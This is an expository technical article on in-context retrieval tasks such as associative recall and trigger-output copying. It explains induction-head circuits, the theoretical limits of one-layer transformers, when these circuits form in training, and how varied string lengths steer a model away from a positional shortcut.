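# In-context retrieval tasks as tests of whether a model has learnt the right rule

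## Tasks whose answer is in the prompt

An in-context retrieval task is a test for a language model in which the prompt both determines the correct answer and contains it. A typical prompt lists some letters, each followed by a digit, and ends by repeating one of the letters. The correct continuation is the digit that followed that letter earlier. Researchers use such tasks to compare neural network designs and to find out what kind of rule a network has learnt when it answers correctly.

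Software cuts text into units called tokens before a language model processes it. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character; in synthetic tasks it is usually one letter or number. The set of possible tokens is the vocabulary. The context is the text that the user has supplied and the model has produced so far. In next-token prediction, the model uses the context to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that that token comes next. Training runs the model on many example sequences and adjusts its parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in each example. The training distribution is the source of those examples, including how often each kind appears. For a synthetic task, it is the procedure the experimenter wrote for generating strings.

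Most large language models use the transformer architecture, whole or in part, and its central operation is attention, a weighted lookup over earlier tokens. At position $t$ an attention layer computes a query vector $q_t$ from the current token and compares it with a key vector $k_i$ for each token up to that point. The comparison yields weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the correspondingly weighted sum of value vectors $v_i$:

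$$a_{ti} = \mathrm{softmax}_{i \le t}\left(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} v_i$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the layer has in effect fetched what that token's vector holds. The weights can depend on what the earlier token is, on where it stands, or on both. Recurrent networks and state space models work differently: they carry a summary of fixed size, which each new token updates, and have no list of earlier tokens to look back over.

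### The family of tasks

The best-known member of the family is associative recall. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, give the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", to which the answer is 3. The letters are keys, the digits are their values, and the repeated C at the end is the query. (These are tokens in the text. Attention's queries, keys and values are vectors inside the model, and the shared names are an unlucky accident of the field.)

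*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) fully specifies such a task. Each prompt contains $n$ distinct keys drawn at random, each paired with an independently drawn value, so two keys may share a value. The pairs are scattered among filler tokens, with a marker before each pair, and the prompt ends with a query marker and one of the keys. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, a correct answer carries $\log_2 V$ bits of information, but the model has to keep $n \log_2 V$ bits because the queried key is revealed only at the end. For a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which is a common choice, that is 13 bits per pair.

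Multi-query recall puts several queries in the same sequence. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the correct answers to the queries A, C, F, E and B are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen small synthetic tasks, uses 128 tokens of context and 32 queries, and counts a sequence as correct only if every answer in it is correct. Under this strict scoring, a model that answers 99% of queries correctly would score about 72% if its errors were independent. The benchmark also has a noisy variant, with distractor tokens between and inside the pairs, and a fuzzy variant, in which each key and value can be several tokens long.

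Trigger-output copying is recall with a single pair. A special trigger token appears twice, and at the second appearance the model must reproduce the token that followed the first. With # as the trigger, "g # r b m d #" should continue with r. In whole-string copying, the model must reproduce everything before a separator, which requires a separate retrieval for each token. For example, "8 3 6 1 9 |" should continue with "8 3 6 1 9".

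Entity binding poses the same problem in ordinary language. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The answer, Ann, comes before "pie", the word the question repeats. This makes the task a little harder than it looks, because a typical transformer attends only to what came earlier. It has not yet reached "pie" when it processes "Ann", and it cannot find the answer by copying whatever followed the matching word.

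### From associative memories to architecture tests

The idea is much older than language models. Psychological accounts of how people associate and retrieve things inspired early network models of associative memory, including those of Willshaw and colleagues in 1969 and Hopfield in 1982, which stored patterns in their connection weights and reconstructed them when needed. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, required a network to learn to recall items within each sequence. They joined a network to an external memory, fed it lists of two to six items, and trained it to return the item that came after a queried one. The better of their two versions was still nearly perfect on lists of twelve. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, gave the task nearly its present form, with strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c" and the answer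 9. With only 20 recurrent units, an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) got 61% of these wrong, while a network with an added short-term associative memory got 2% wrong. By 2022 the task had become a test of language-model architectures. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, found that two-layer attention models solved it completely, while two existing state space designs reached 86% and 78%. They built a new layer, H3, to supply what those designs lacked, and it scored 99.8%.

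In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that gated convolutions, a class of alternatives to attention that use less compute and include H3, still predicted real text less well than attention did. They then picked out the tokens that completed a two-token sequence already present in the context but rare in the training data, so a model would mostly have to recall them from the context. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the gap on average. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

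The synthetic task had missed this because it was too easy. Each string had one query, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Ordinary text can require several recalls in one pass, over varying distances and from a vocabulary of many thousands. The multi-query version includes these features. On it, two-layer gated convolutions needed a width that grew with sequence length, while attention handled every length tested at a width of 64.

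Recurrent models may struggle with these tasks partly because they are hard to train. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that modern recurrent models succeed only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of each training adjustment), which a coarse search can miss. After finer tuning, Mamba, a state space model known to fail on long sequences, solved the multi-query task at fairly small widths. Other designs still did worse than attention at small widths. A failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture can do unless it has been properly tuned.

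### Learnt in training, read at run time

The phrase "learns from context" covers two different things. As a model processes "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", it picks up the new fact that C goes with 3 and holds it in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes along the way. It learnt the procedure for finding C's partner during training, and that procedure is stored in the weights and stays the same from one prompt to the next.

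*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example in which one answer uses both kinds of knowledge. A passage places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. Only the passage links Bob to Thailand, but the association between Thailand's capital and Bangkok is stored in the model's weights. Answering from such stored associations is called in-weights recall. Because "Bangkok" never appears in the prompt, this is strictly a retrieval task combined with a factual question.

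Experimenters who want to test retrieval alone prevent in-weights recall by drawing new random pairings for every string, so C may go with 3 in one string and 8 in the next. Over the whole of training, each digit follows C equally often, so a model that looked only at the queried key would have to guess among ten digits and would be right one time in ten. Memorising whole strings doesn't help either, because a string of four letter-digit pairs and a query, like the one from Ba and colleagues, can take about 14 billion forms, and they generated 100,000 for training. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) note in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* that the model need not learn any information from outside the prompt.

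Zuhri and colleagues also include the opposite task, in which the model learns a table of 10,000 keys whose values never change. Almost all of the 24 architectures they tested do well on it, including many that struggle with recall, which is good evidence that the two abilities are separate.

Even when the pairings are random, other features of the string may be predictable. If keys and values come from separate vocabularies, as in the experiments of Arora, Rathi and colleagues, a model can learn which tokens are possible answers. If it then ignored the query and returned any value from the list, it would be right about once in $n$ times. The layout of the string can also repeat from one example to the next, and a model can learn that pattern just as it can learn the task.

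### Two rules with the same score

In this setting, a rule assigns an answer to each possible context. The right generalising rule gives the correct answer on every input that the task definition allows, including kinds that never occurred in training. A shortcut is correct on the training distribution but wrong on other allowed inputs. The mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces the answer, and two models can follow the same rule by different mechanisms.

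An experimenter might generate strings for trigger-output copying with as many filler letters before the first trigger (#) as between the first output and the second trigger. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this set-up. One rule that fits the data is to find the earlier # and return the token after it, but another is to ignore the # and return the token in the middle of the string.

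| Where the string is used | String | Correct answer | Token after the earlier # | Token in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | p # k m # | k | k | k |
| Training | d g # b h c # | b | b | b |
| Training | m a f # s d k j # | s | s | s |
| Test, same layout | k c # f a h # | f | f | f |
| Test, unequal filler | g # r b m d # | r | r | b |
| Test, unequal filler | c h a # n f # | n | n | # |

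The two rules agree in the first four rows because the two stretches of filler are equally long. With $\ell$ filler letters in each stretch, the string up to the second trigger has $2\ell + 3$ tokens and the answer is token number $\ell + 2$, which is always the middle one. The middle rule is therefore right on every string the recipe can produce, including any held-out test examples made with the same recipe. Separating the two rules requires an out-of-distribution test, one whose inputs differ in a stated way from the training inputs. Here, the test strings differ by having stretches of filler of unequal length.

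An evaluator cannot tell from accuracy alone which rule a model has learnt. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, so two rules that give the same output on every test item get the same score. A result of 100% narrows the possibilities to the rules that fit all the test items, but does not show which of them the model has learnt. To tell those rules apart, the evaluator needs inputs on which they disagree, or some way of examining the mechanism.

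Whether the middle rule counts as a shortcut depends on the task definition. Kawata and colleagues allow any two filler lengths that fit within the maximum context, equal or not, so the rule fails on some inputs. If they allowed only equal lengths, returning the middle token would always be correct and would not be a shortcut.

As early as 2014, Graves and colleagues tested whether networks had learnt a rule for copying by training them on sequences of up to 20 random vectors and then giving them longer ones. The LSTM was almost perfect up to length 20 but failed soon beyond it. The network with external memory kept copying, which they took as a sign that it had learnt some form of copying algorithm. They then inspected its memory operations to see which. At length 120, it wrote one vector twice, which pushed every later vector back by one place. The copy was close to right, but the measured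 error was high because outputs were compared position by position.

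## How a transformer retrieves by matching content

Transformers have a well-understood mechanism for the rule "find the earlier C and return the token after it". It consists of two attention heads in successive layers. A head is a single attention lookup with its own query, key and value vectors, and an attention layer usually runs several heads in parallel.

Researchers at Anthropic discovered the mechanism in 2021 while reverse-engineering small models made only of attention layers. They named the second of the two heads an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, which here means inferring that if B followed A before, it will probably follow A again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defined these heads by their behaviour, which made it possible to look for them in larger models too. The test uses a sequence of random tokens that occurs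 twice. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and raises its predicted probability.

### The two heads, step by step

In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is at position 4 and the query is at position 9. Attending from the final C to the earlier C doesn't retrieve the 3, because the model computed the vector at the earlier C before it reached the 3. The circuit solves this by first passing information one position forward.

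The previous-token head, in the first layer, does this by attending by position, always to the token just before. Suppose at position 4 it gives a score of 5 to position 3 and a score of 0 to positions 1, 2 and 4. The softmax turns these into a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 0.98$ for position 3 and less than 0.01 for each of the others, so the head's output is almost entirely a copy of C. The layer adds that copy to the vector at position 4, which now represents a 3 that came after a C. In the construction in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the head also transforms the copied token, so that "came after C" and "is C" are represented by different directions and a later layer can tell them apart.

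The induction head is in the second layer. At position 9 it computes its query from the current token, C, and it computes its keys from the stored predecessors. Suppose that a match scores 6 and a mismatch scores 0, ignoring the small leftovers from the first head:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
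| Stored predecessor | none | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |
| Score against the query C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight after the softmax | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.981 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The head's values carry the tokens themselves, so its output is 98% the vector for 3, and the model predicts 3. (If C had occurred earlier with two different digits, two positions would match, which is a problem for a later section.)

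Trained models do develop this circuit. It is unusually easy to see in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), where each head can attend to at most one earlier position. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on multi-query recall, the first head copied each key into the representation of its value, and the second attended from the repeated key to that value. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output but kept everything they passed to the second layer. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, which shows that by the end of training the first-layer heads mattered almost entirely for what they supplied to the second layer.

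### Why one layer is usually too few

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can follow this rule only if its size grows at least in proportion to the sequence length $n$. They measure size as the product $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the length of the vectors, and $p$ is the number of bits of numerical precision.

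The proof recasts the model's task as a game. Alice holds $k$ secret bits and Bob holds a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so no message shorter than $k$ bits can always work. A single string can hold both players' information. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's number is 3, the string is "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?", with Alice's bits in the even positions and Bob's question mark just before the third of them. A model that returns whatever followed the earlier question mark gives Bob the bit he needs.

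In a single layer, what each token contributes to the weighted average depends only on that token and its position. It can't depend on the token's neighbour. Alice can therefore total the contributions of her own tokens without knowing where Bob's question mark is, and send him the total. Bob adds his tokens' share and reads off the model's answer. Alice's message takes at most $C \cdot hmp$ bits for some constant $C$, so a model that always answers correctly must satisfy

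$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, but its precision has to grow in proportion to $\log n$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each can also match on any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of just one.

The theorem limits small one-layer models but not large ones. In a copying experiment with 500 tokens, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that a one-layer model needed vectors of length 128 or more, while a two-layer model succeeded with 16. A single layer can succeed, though inefficiently, by pooling most of the context into one position and leaving the lookup to the feed-forward part of the network, which processes each position separately.

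The obstacle disappears if each position already knows its predecessor. *Physics of Language Models* added a small component that mixes each position with its near neighbours, and a single layer then also copied 500 tokens with vectors of length 16. Olsson and colleagues had tried something similar. They let each head blend the key vector of every token with that of the token before it, in a proportion learnt during training. One-layer language models, which otherwise made little use of distant context, then learnt to use it, and deeper models learnt to do so earlier. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, built the predecessor directly into the input. The vector at position $h$ is the sum of one code for the current token and another for the previous token:

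$$x_h = E(z_h) + \tilde{E}(z_{h-1}).$$

They proved that, with this change to the input, one attention layer solves trigger-output copying. Their title appears to conflict with Sanford and colleagues' title only because the inputs differ.

### New symbols and longer distances

Olsson and colleagues stress that an induction head carries out an algorithm and does not store a table of word pairs. The rule applies whatever A and B are, which is why random sequences work as a test. Whether a particular trained model has this generality depends on how it computes the match. Write $e_x$ for the vector of the current token and $e_y$ for that of a stored predecessor. The score is then roughly $e_x^\top M e_y$, where the matrix $M$ combines the weights of both heads. If $M$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is large whenever $x$ and $y$ are the same token, including a token that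 never served as a key in training. But $M$ could also be a sum of separate terms, one for each key in the training data:

$$M = \sum_{k \in \text{training keys}} \lambda_k\, e_k e_k^\top.$$

This second matrix works just as well on familiar keys, but if the token vectors are at right angles, it gives a new key a score of zero. Both matrices match by content, but only the first is the right rule for a task that allows any symbol as a key.

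The model of Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang is of the second kind. They proved that after $\ln(N)/\eta$ training steps, where $N$ is the vocabulary size and $\eta$ the learning rate, it copies a value it has never had to produce before with probability at least one half. However, its matching weights cover only the trigger tokens in the training set, so a new trigger would match nothing, and testing only new values would not reveal this.

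Distance is simpler in principle. The first head always looks back one step, and the second compares tokens regardless of position, so a match 500 tokens back scores the same as one five tokens back. But the match's share of the softmax weight falls as the number of competing tokens grows. If the match scores 6 and every other token scores 0, the match gets 98% of the weight against eight competitors but only 29% against 1,000. To keep more than half the weight, its score has to exceed the natural logarithm of the number of competitors. A model trained on short strings may never have needed scores that high, so it can fail on long strings even when it follows the right rule.

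### A two-layer model learns to copy

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed the circuit forming in about the smallest model that can implement it, which has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Each training string was 64 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 64, and contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice, with random filler around both copies. Every training step used new strings. Some tokens were much more common than others in training, whereas the out-of-distribution test used equally common tokens and a longer repeated segment of 25 tokens.

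At first the model learnt only which tokens were common. This lowered its error on strings like the training ones, but not on the test with equal token frequencies. Then, at around step 2,000, the error fell sharply on both. The predicted probabilities of a one-layer model trained on the same data still followed the token frequencies after 20,000 steps.

To see what had changed inside the two-layer model, Song and colleagues compared the weights the first head uses to write its output with the weights the second head uses to compute its match scores. They measured how closely the ten most important directions of each set lined up. At the start, the alignment was about what random weights would give. It rose abruptly as the error fell, and the product of the two sets of weights developed a strong diagonal, as expected of a matrix close to a multiple of the identity. The first head also attended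 to the previous token on completely random strings, so it was working by position, while the second matched by token. This is good evidence that the model had learnt the two-step circuit and that the circuit produced the out-of-distribution success.

It is weaker evidence about new symbols, because the test used the same 64 tokens as training. The diagonal doesn't resolve this either, because with 64 tokens and vectors of length 64, a sum of separate terms for every token could look much like the identity matrix.

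The variety of the training data mattered too. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool, the model took longer to learn the rule as the pool shrank from 1,000 segments to 750. With fewer than about 740 segments, it failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though with a small pool it could still get a low error on familiar strings by memorising the segments.

They found signs of the same reliance on induction heads in large language models, including on unfamiliar symbols. They replaced the names and objects in school mathematics problems with strings such as "@%". Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, solved 96% of the rewritten problems. It solved 51% after they removed its 250 strongest induction heads, and 94% after they removed 250 random heads instead. The older Llama2-70B fell from 87% to 10% without its strongest induction heads, and to 76% without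 random heads.

### What decides how soon the circuit forms

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly in language models with more than one layer, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use distant context improved sharply over the same period. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trace such jumps to how attention is spread at the start of training. An untrained head spreads its weight almost evenly, so in a sequence of $T$ tokens the one that matters gets a share of about $1/T$. That token has little influence on the output, so the model receives only a faint signal about what to do with it. Once the model has learnt a little, attending to the token becomes slightly more useful, attention grows, and the signal strengthens, so progress is slow for a long time and then very fast. In a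 simplified model with $d$-dimensional vectors, the time to leave the initial plateau grows roughly as $T\sqrt{d}$.

They then trained two-layer transformers on associative recall and recorded how long each took to reach 5% accuracy. The results followed a power law in the vocabulary size and the number of pairs:

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}.$$

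Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplies the wait by about 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by about 4.8. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the number of pairs matters so much because the model has to learn two sharp attention patterns, each useful only once the other exists. The two patterns did form together, in a single jump.

Repeating the queried key several times within a string made the circuit form up to four times sooner, and making two particular tokens more common as queries across the whole training set made it form up to twice as fast. Zucchet and colleagues measured both speed-ups on ordinary strings, without repetition, so what the models had learnt carried over. With too much repetition, however, models learnt shortcuts instead of the right rule, such as returning the most frequent value in the string, which is often correct when the queried key occurs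 at least twice. These shortcuts failed on ordinary strings, although in some runs accuracy there began to recover late in training.

Ordinary text gives a partly different picture. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when induction heads appear: the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and the context size $C$, which is the length of each sequence in tokens. The number of training tokens needed is about

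$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, this predicts about 46 million tokens with a batch of 16 and about 410 million with a batch of 512. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how much of the training text contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster once they had begun to form, but had no significant effect on when they began. This seems to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' result, though probably not deeply. Zucchet and colleagues measured the time to reach 5% accuracy, which includes some of the strengthening, whereas Aoyama and colleagues separated onset from later growth. More repetition was also associated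 with earlier onset in Aoyama and colleagues' data (a correlation of −0.64), and they had so few training runs that they could have missed a real effect.

### How much fits in the vectors

The account so far leaves out the limited size of the vectors. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the vector at each position has 768 numbers, and each head passes information through only 64. Position 4 in the example would have to hold the 3, a copy of C and whatever else the model needs there. The induction head would have to pass the 3 through 64 numbers without confusing it with any of about 50,000 other tokens. A critic of the textbook account, writing on an online research forum, argued that this requires heavy compression, which makes the circuit unlikely to work equally well for every A and B.

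The critic tested a two-layer attention-only model with 256 numbers per position and 32 per head. The strings had the form AB…A, with ten random tokens in each gap, and the control was the same string with everything except the final A shuffled. The critic measured how much the log-odds of B rose when the pair AB was intact, using the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary and 256 strings per token in each role. The effect was strong for almost every token, but the model differed from an ideal induction head in two ways. The size of the effect varied widely from token to token, and the tokens whose vectors were closest to B's also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B did.

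The forum experiments undermine the textbook claim that trained models apply the rule perfectly to all tokens. An average over random symbols can hide a minority on which the circuit is weak. Limited width still does not rule out exact matching, because the construction that Sanford and colleagues cite needs only vectors of fixed length. The compression is real, but a model can tolerate much of it. When Song and colleagues restricted a quarter of GPT-2's heads to matching within a shared space of just 50 dimensions, the model copied almost as well as before. Removing that space from the same heads badly damaged copying.

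### A separate pathway for copying

Part of the capacity problem lies after the induction head has done its work. A language model's last step, the output layer, turns one vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the same narrow channel carries the training signal back. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second route to the output. It scores the positions in the context in the same way as attention does and gives weight $\alpha(\tau)$ to position $\tau$. The probability of copying token $v$ is the total weight on the positions where $v$ stands, and the model mixes this with its usual prediction:

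$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau).$$

The model learns from ordinary next-token prediction how large to make $\lambda$ at each step, and so when to copy.

One experiment removes the search from the task. Every string repeats a single symbol, so any earlier position holds the answer. A standard model with vectors of length 576 reached only 34% accuracy when the vocabulary had 512,000 symbols, while a model with the extra copying route solved the task at every vocabulary size tried. The extra route did not improve models that read text as single bytes, which have a vocabulary of only 257. Both results suggest that the output layer causes the difficulty, so a model may fail a retrieval test with a very large vocabulary for reasons unrelated to finding the answer.

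Godey and Artzi also tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on Olsson and colleagues' task, in which a random sequence is followed by its repeat. Full-attention models with the copying route predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length. Standard models got worse as the distance grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, well within its training range, the standard full-attention model did worse than if it had assigned every token in the vocabulary equal probability. The ideal circuit can copy any symbol at any distance, but this model falls well short of that even though it contains induction heads.

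The copying route also reduced the number of induction heads. Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if, on average, it gave more than 0.3 of its attention to the correct earlier token. On sequences of 128 tokens, the standard models had 13 to 15 of these heads, while the models with the copying route had four. Usually one of the four was sharply focused and did most of the copying. The models with the copying route copied better despite having fewer induction heads, so the number of these heads is a poor guide to how well a model copies.

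## When position gives the answer away

A transformer that could learn the induction circuit may learn a simpler rule if the answer's position is always predictable. Kawata and colleagues worked out when this happens in trigger-output copying with equal stretches of filler, where the right rule and the middle-token rule both fit all the training data. Which rule a model learns depends on how much the training strings vary in length.

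### Why the middle is always right

If a string has $\ell_1$ filler tokens before the first trigger and $\ell_2$ between that trigger's output and the second trigger, the second trigger is at position $T = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + 3$ and the answer is at position $\ell_1 + 2$. The answer is at the middle position, $(T+1)/2$, only when $\ell_1 = \ell_2$. The two lengths are always equal in training because Kawata and colleagues draw one length $\ell$ for each string and use it for both stretches.

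| | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | String | $T$ | Correct answer | Middle token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 3 | k c a # f b h d # | 9 | f (position 5) | f (position 5) |
| Test | 1 | 5 | k # r b m d a f # | 9 | r (position 3) | m (position 5) |

The second trigger is at position 9 in both strings, so a model that relies only on that position will look at position 5 in both. On the test string, it returns m instead of r.

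The middle rule also holds when training mixes several lengths, but a model that has a separate code for each position cannot learn "go to the middle" as one fact. If $\ell$ ranges from 3 to 8, the second trigger can be at position 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19, and the answer is at position 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 respectively. The model has to learn all six pairings, and each training string contains an example of only one.

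### A positional term and an induction term

To make the learning simple enough to calculate, Kawata and colleagues used a single attention layer. The vector at each position encodes the position, the token there and, as in Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's model, the token before it, so one layer can implement the right rule. All the weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value weights, followed by one on the matrix $W$ that determines the attention scores.

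Write $p_i$ for the code for position $i$, $e_w$ for the code for "this token is $w$", and $\tilde e_w$ for the code for "the previous token is $w$". With one trigger $w$ and one training length $\ell$, the learnt matrix is approximately

$$W \;\propto\; \frac{1}{T}\Big[\,(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3})\,p_T^\top \;+\; \tilde e_w\, e_w^\top\Big].$$

The first term is the positional shortcut, which attends from position $T$ to positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$. Position $\ell+3$ is useful because its vector also contains the answer, as the previous token. The second term is the induction rule, which attends from a $w$ to whatever came after a $w$. The formula omits two cross terms, one of which matters for the errors described below. The factor $1/T$ reflects the weak training signal each position gets while attention is still spread evenly.

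Now let length $\ell$ occur with probability $q_\ell$, and write $T_\ell = 2\ell+3$. The matrix becomes

$$W \;\propto\; \sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{T_\ell}\,(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3})\,p_{T_\ell}^\top \;+\; \Big(\sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{T_\ell}\Big)\,\tilde e_w\, e_w^\top .$$

Training strings of every length strengthen the same induction term, but each string strengthens only the positional link from where its second trigger appears. For example, a string with its second trigger at position 9 strengthens the link from 9 but not the link from 11. A test string also activates only one positional link, so the shortcut benefits from training on strings of just one length, while the induction rule benefits from training on all of them.

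The test string from the table shows how this can change the answer. Suppose there are two possible triggers, which halves the induction term for reasons explained below. Up to a common factor, and without the cross terms, the scores are:

| Training lengths | Score of position 5 (middle) | Score of position 3 (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally common | 1/54 ≈ 0.019 | 0.038 |

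The middle scores twice as much as the answer when there is one training length, but only half as much when there are six. The large learning rate then magnifies the difference, so the softmax gives almost all the weight to whichever scores higher. Kawata and colleagues trained a model in each setting, with a vocabulary of 16, and plotted the learnt matrices. The model trained on one length had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a comparatively weak induction term. In the model trained on six, the positional links were faint and spread out, and the induction term dominated.

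### The max-sum ratio

The contest is between the strongest single positional link and the sum that feeds the induction term. Since $T_\ell$ grows roughly in proportion to $\ell$, Kawata and colleagues replace one with the other and define the max-sum ratio of a length distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as

$$R(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A low ratio means varied data. If all strings have the same length, the maximum is the whole sum and $R = 1$. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, the probabilities cancel and

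$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+1/5+1/6+1/7+1/8} \approx 0.27.$$

The ratio also depends on how common each length is and how long the strings are. If 90% of the strings had length 3 and lengths 4 to 8 made up 2% each, there would still be six lengths, but $R$ would be about 0.94, almost as bad as having only one. Longer strings lower the ratio because the shortest length dominates the sum less, so six equally common lengths from 10 to 15 give about 0.20.

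Kawata and colleagues proved that this ratio determines which rule the model learns. Their result uses two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, where $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of different triggers. If $R$ is below the lower threshold, the trained model answers correctly for every pair of filler lengths that fits within the maximum context. If $R$ is above the upper one, the model fails on some allowed strings. The proof constructs such a string by filling both gaps with copies of one token, so that a model biased towards the middle outputs the filler.

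Because "of order" leaves the constants unspecified, the theorem does not settle whether a ratio of 0.27 is low enough for two triggers. It also does not cover ratios between the two thresholds. The proof assumes at least four filler tokens in each stretch, so the illustration with $\ell = 3$ falls just outside it.

More triggers make the right rule harder to learn because the induction term needs a separate entry for each trigger. With ten triggers, the model learns each entry from only a tenth of the strings. The position of the answer does not depend on the trigger, so all strings of a given length still strengthen the same positional link. The induction term therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ while the positional term does not change, and the data have to be more varied to compensate.

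Those separate entries also limit the theorem to tokens that served as triggers in training. As with Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's model, a new trigger would match almost nothing. The theorem does cover familiar triggers in new positions, and this task definition requires nothing more.

The result holds even with unlimited training data. Adding more strings of a single length would not help, because they strengthen both terms equally. With a large enough finite sample, the same transition occurs with high probability, but more varied lengths require more strings. For $K$ equally common lengths, the sample size that suffices for the step on the attention matrix grows in proportion to $K$.

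### The price of variety

Adding lengths lowers the ratio slowly if the shortest strings stay in the mix. When lengths 1 to $K$ are equally common, the ratio falls only as $1/\log K$. If the threshold is exactly $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, training with four triggers would have to cover every length from 1 to 31, but only 4 to 10 if the shortest length were 4. With ten triggers, it would have to cover 1 to 12,367, but only 10 to 26 if the shortest length were 10.

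The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the string's length, however, so Kawata and colleagues looked for the length distribution with the lowest average $\ell^2$ among those with $R \le 1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The optimum uses only the lengths from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, with probabilities proportional to length. For four triggers, these are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each $q_\ell/\ell$ is then 0.1, so $R = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, exactly at the limit.

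| Training lengths | Max-sum ratio | Average $\ell^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, equally common | 0.48 | 7.5 |
| 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 4 to 10, equally common | 0.23 | 53 |
| 1 to 31, equally common | 0.25 | 336 |

If the ratio is at most one quarter, no length can contribute more than a quarter of the sum, so there must be at least four lengths. If there are exactly four, each must contribute exactly a quarter, so the probabilities must be proportional to length. The four shortest lengths then give the smallest average $\ell^2$. The same calculation for $n$ triggers gives an average $\ell^2$ of $n(n+1)/2$, so the average $\ell^2$ needed to steer the model towards the right rule grows roughly with the square of the number of triggers.

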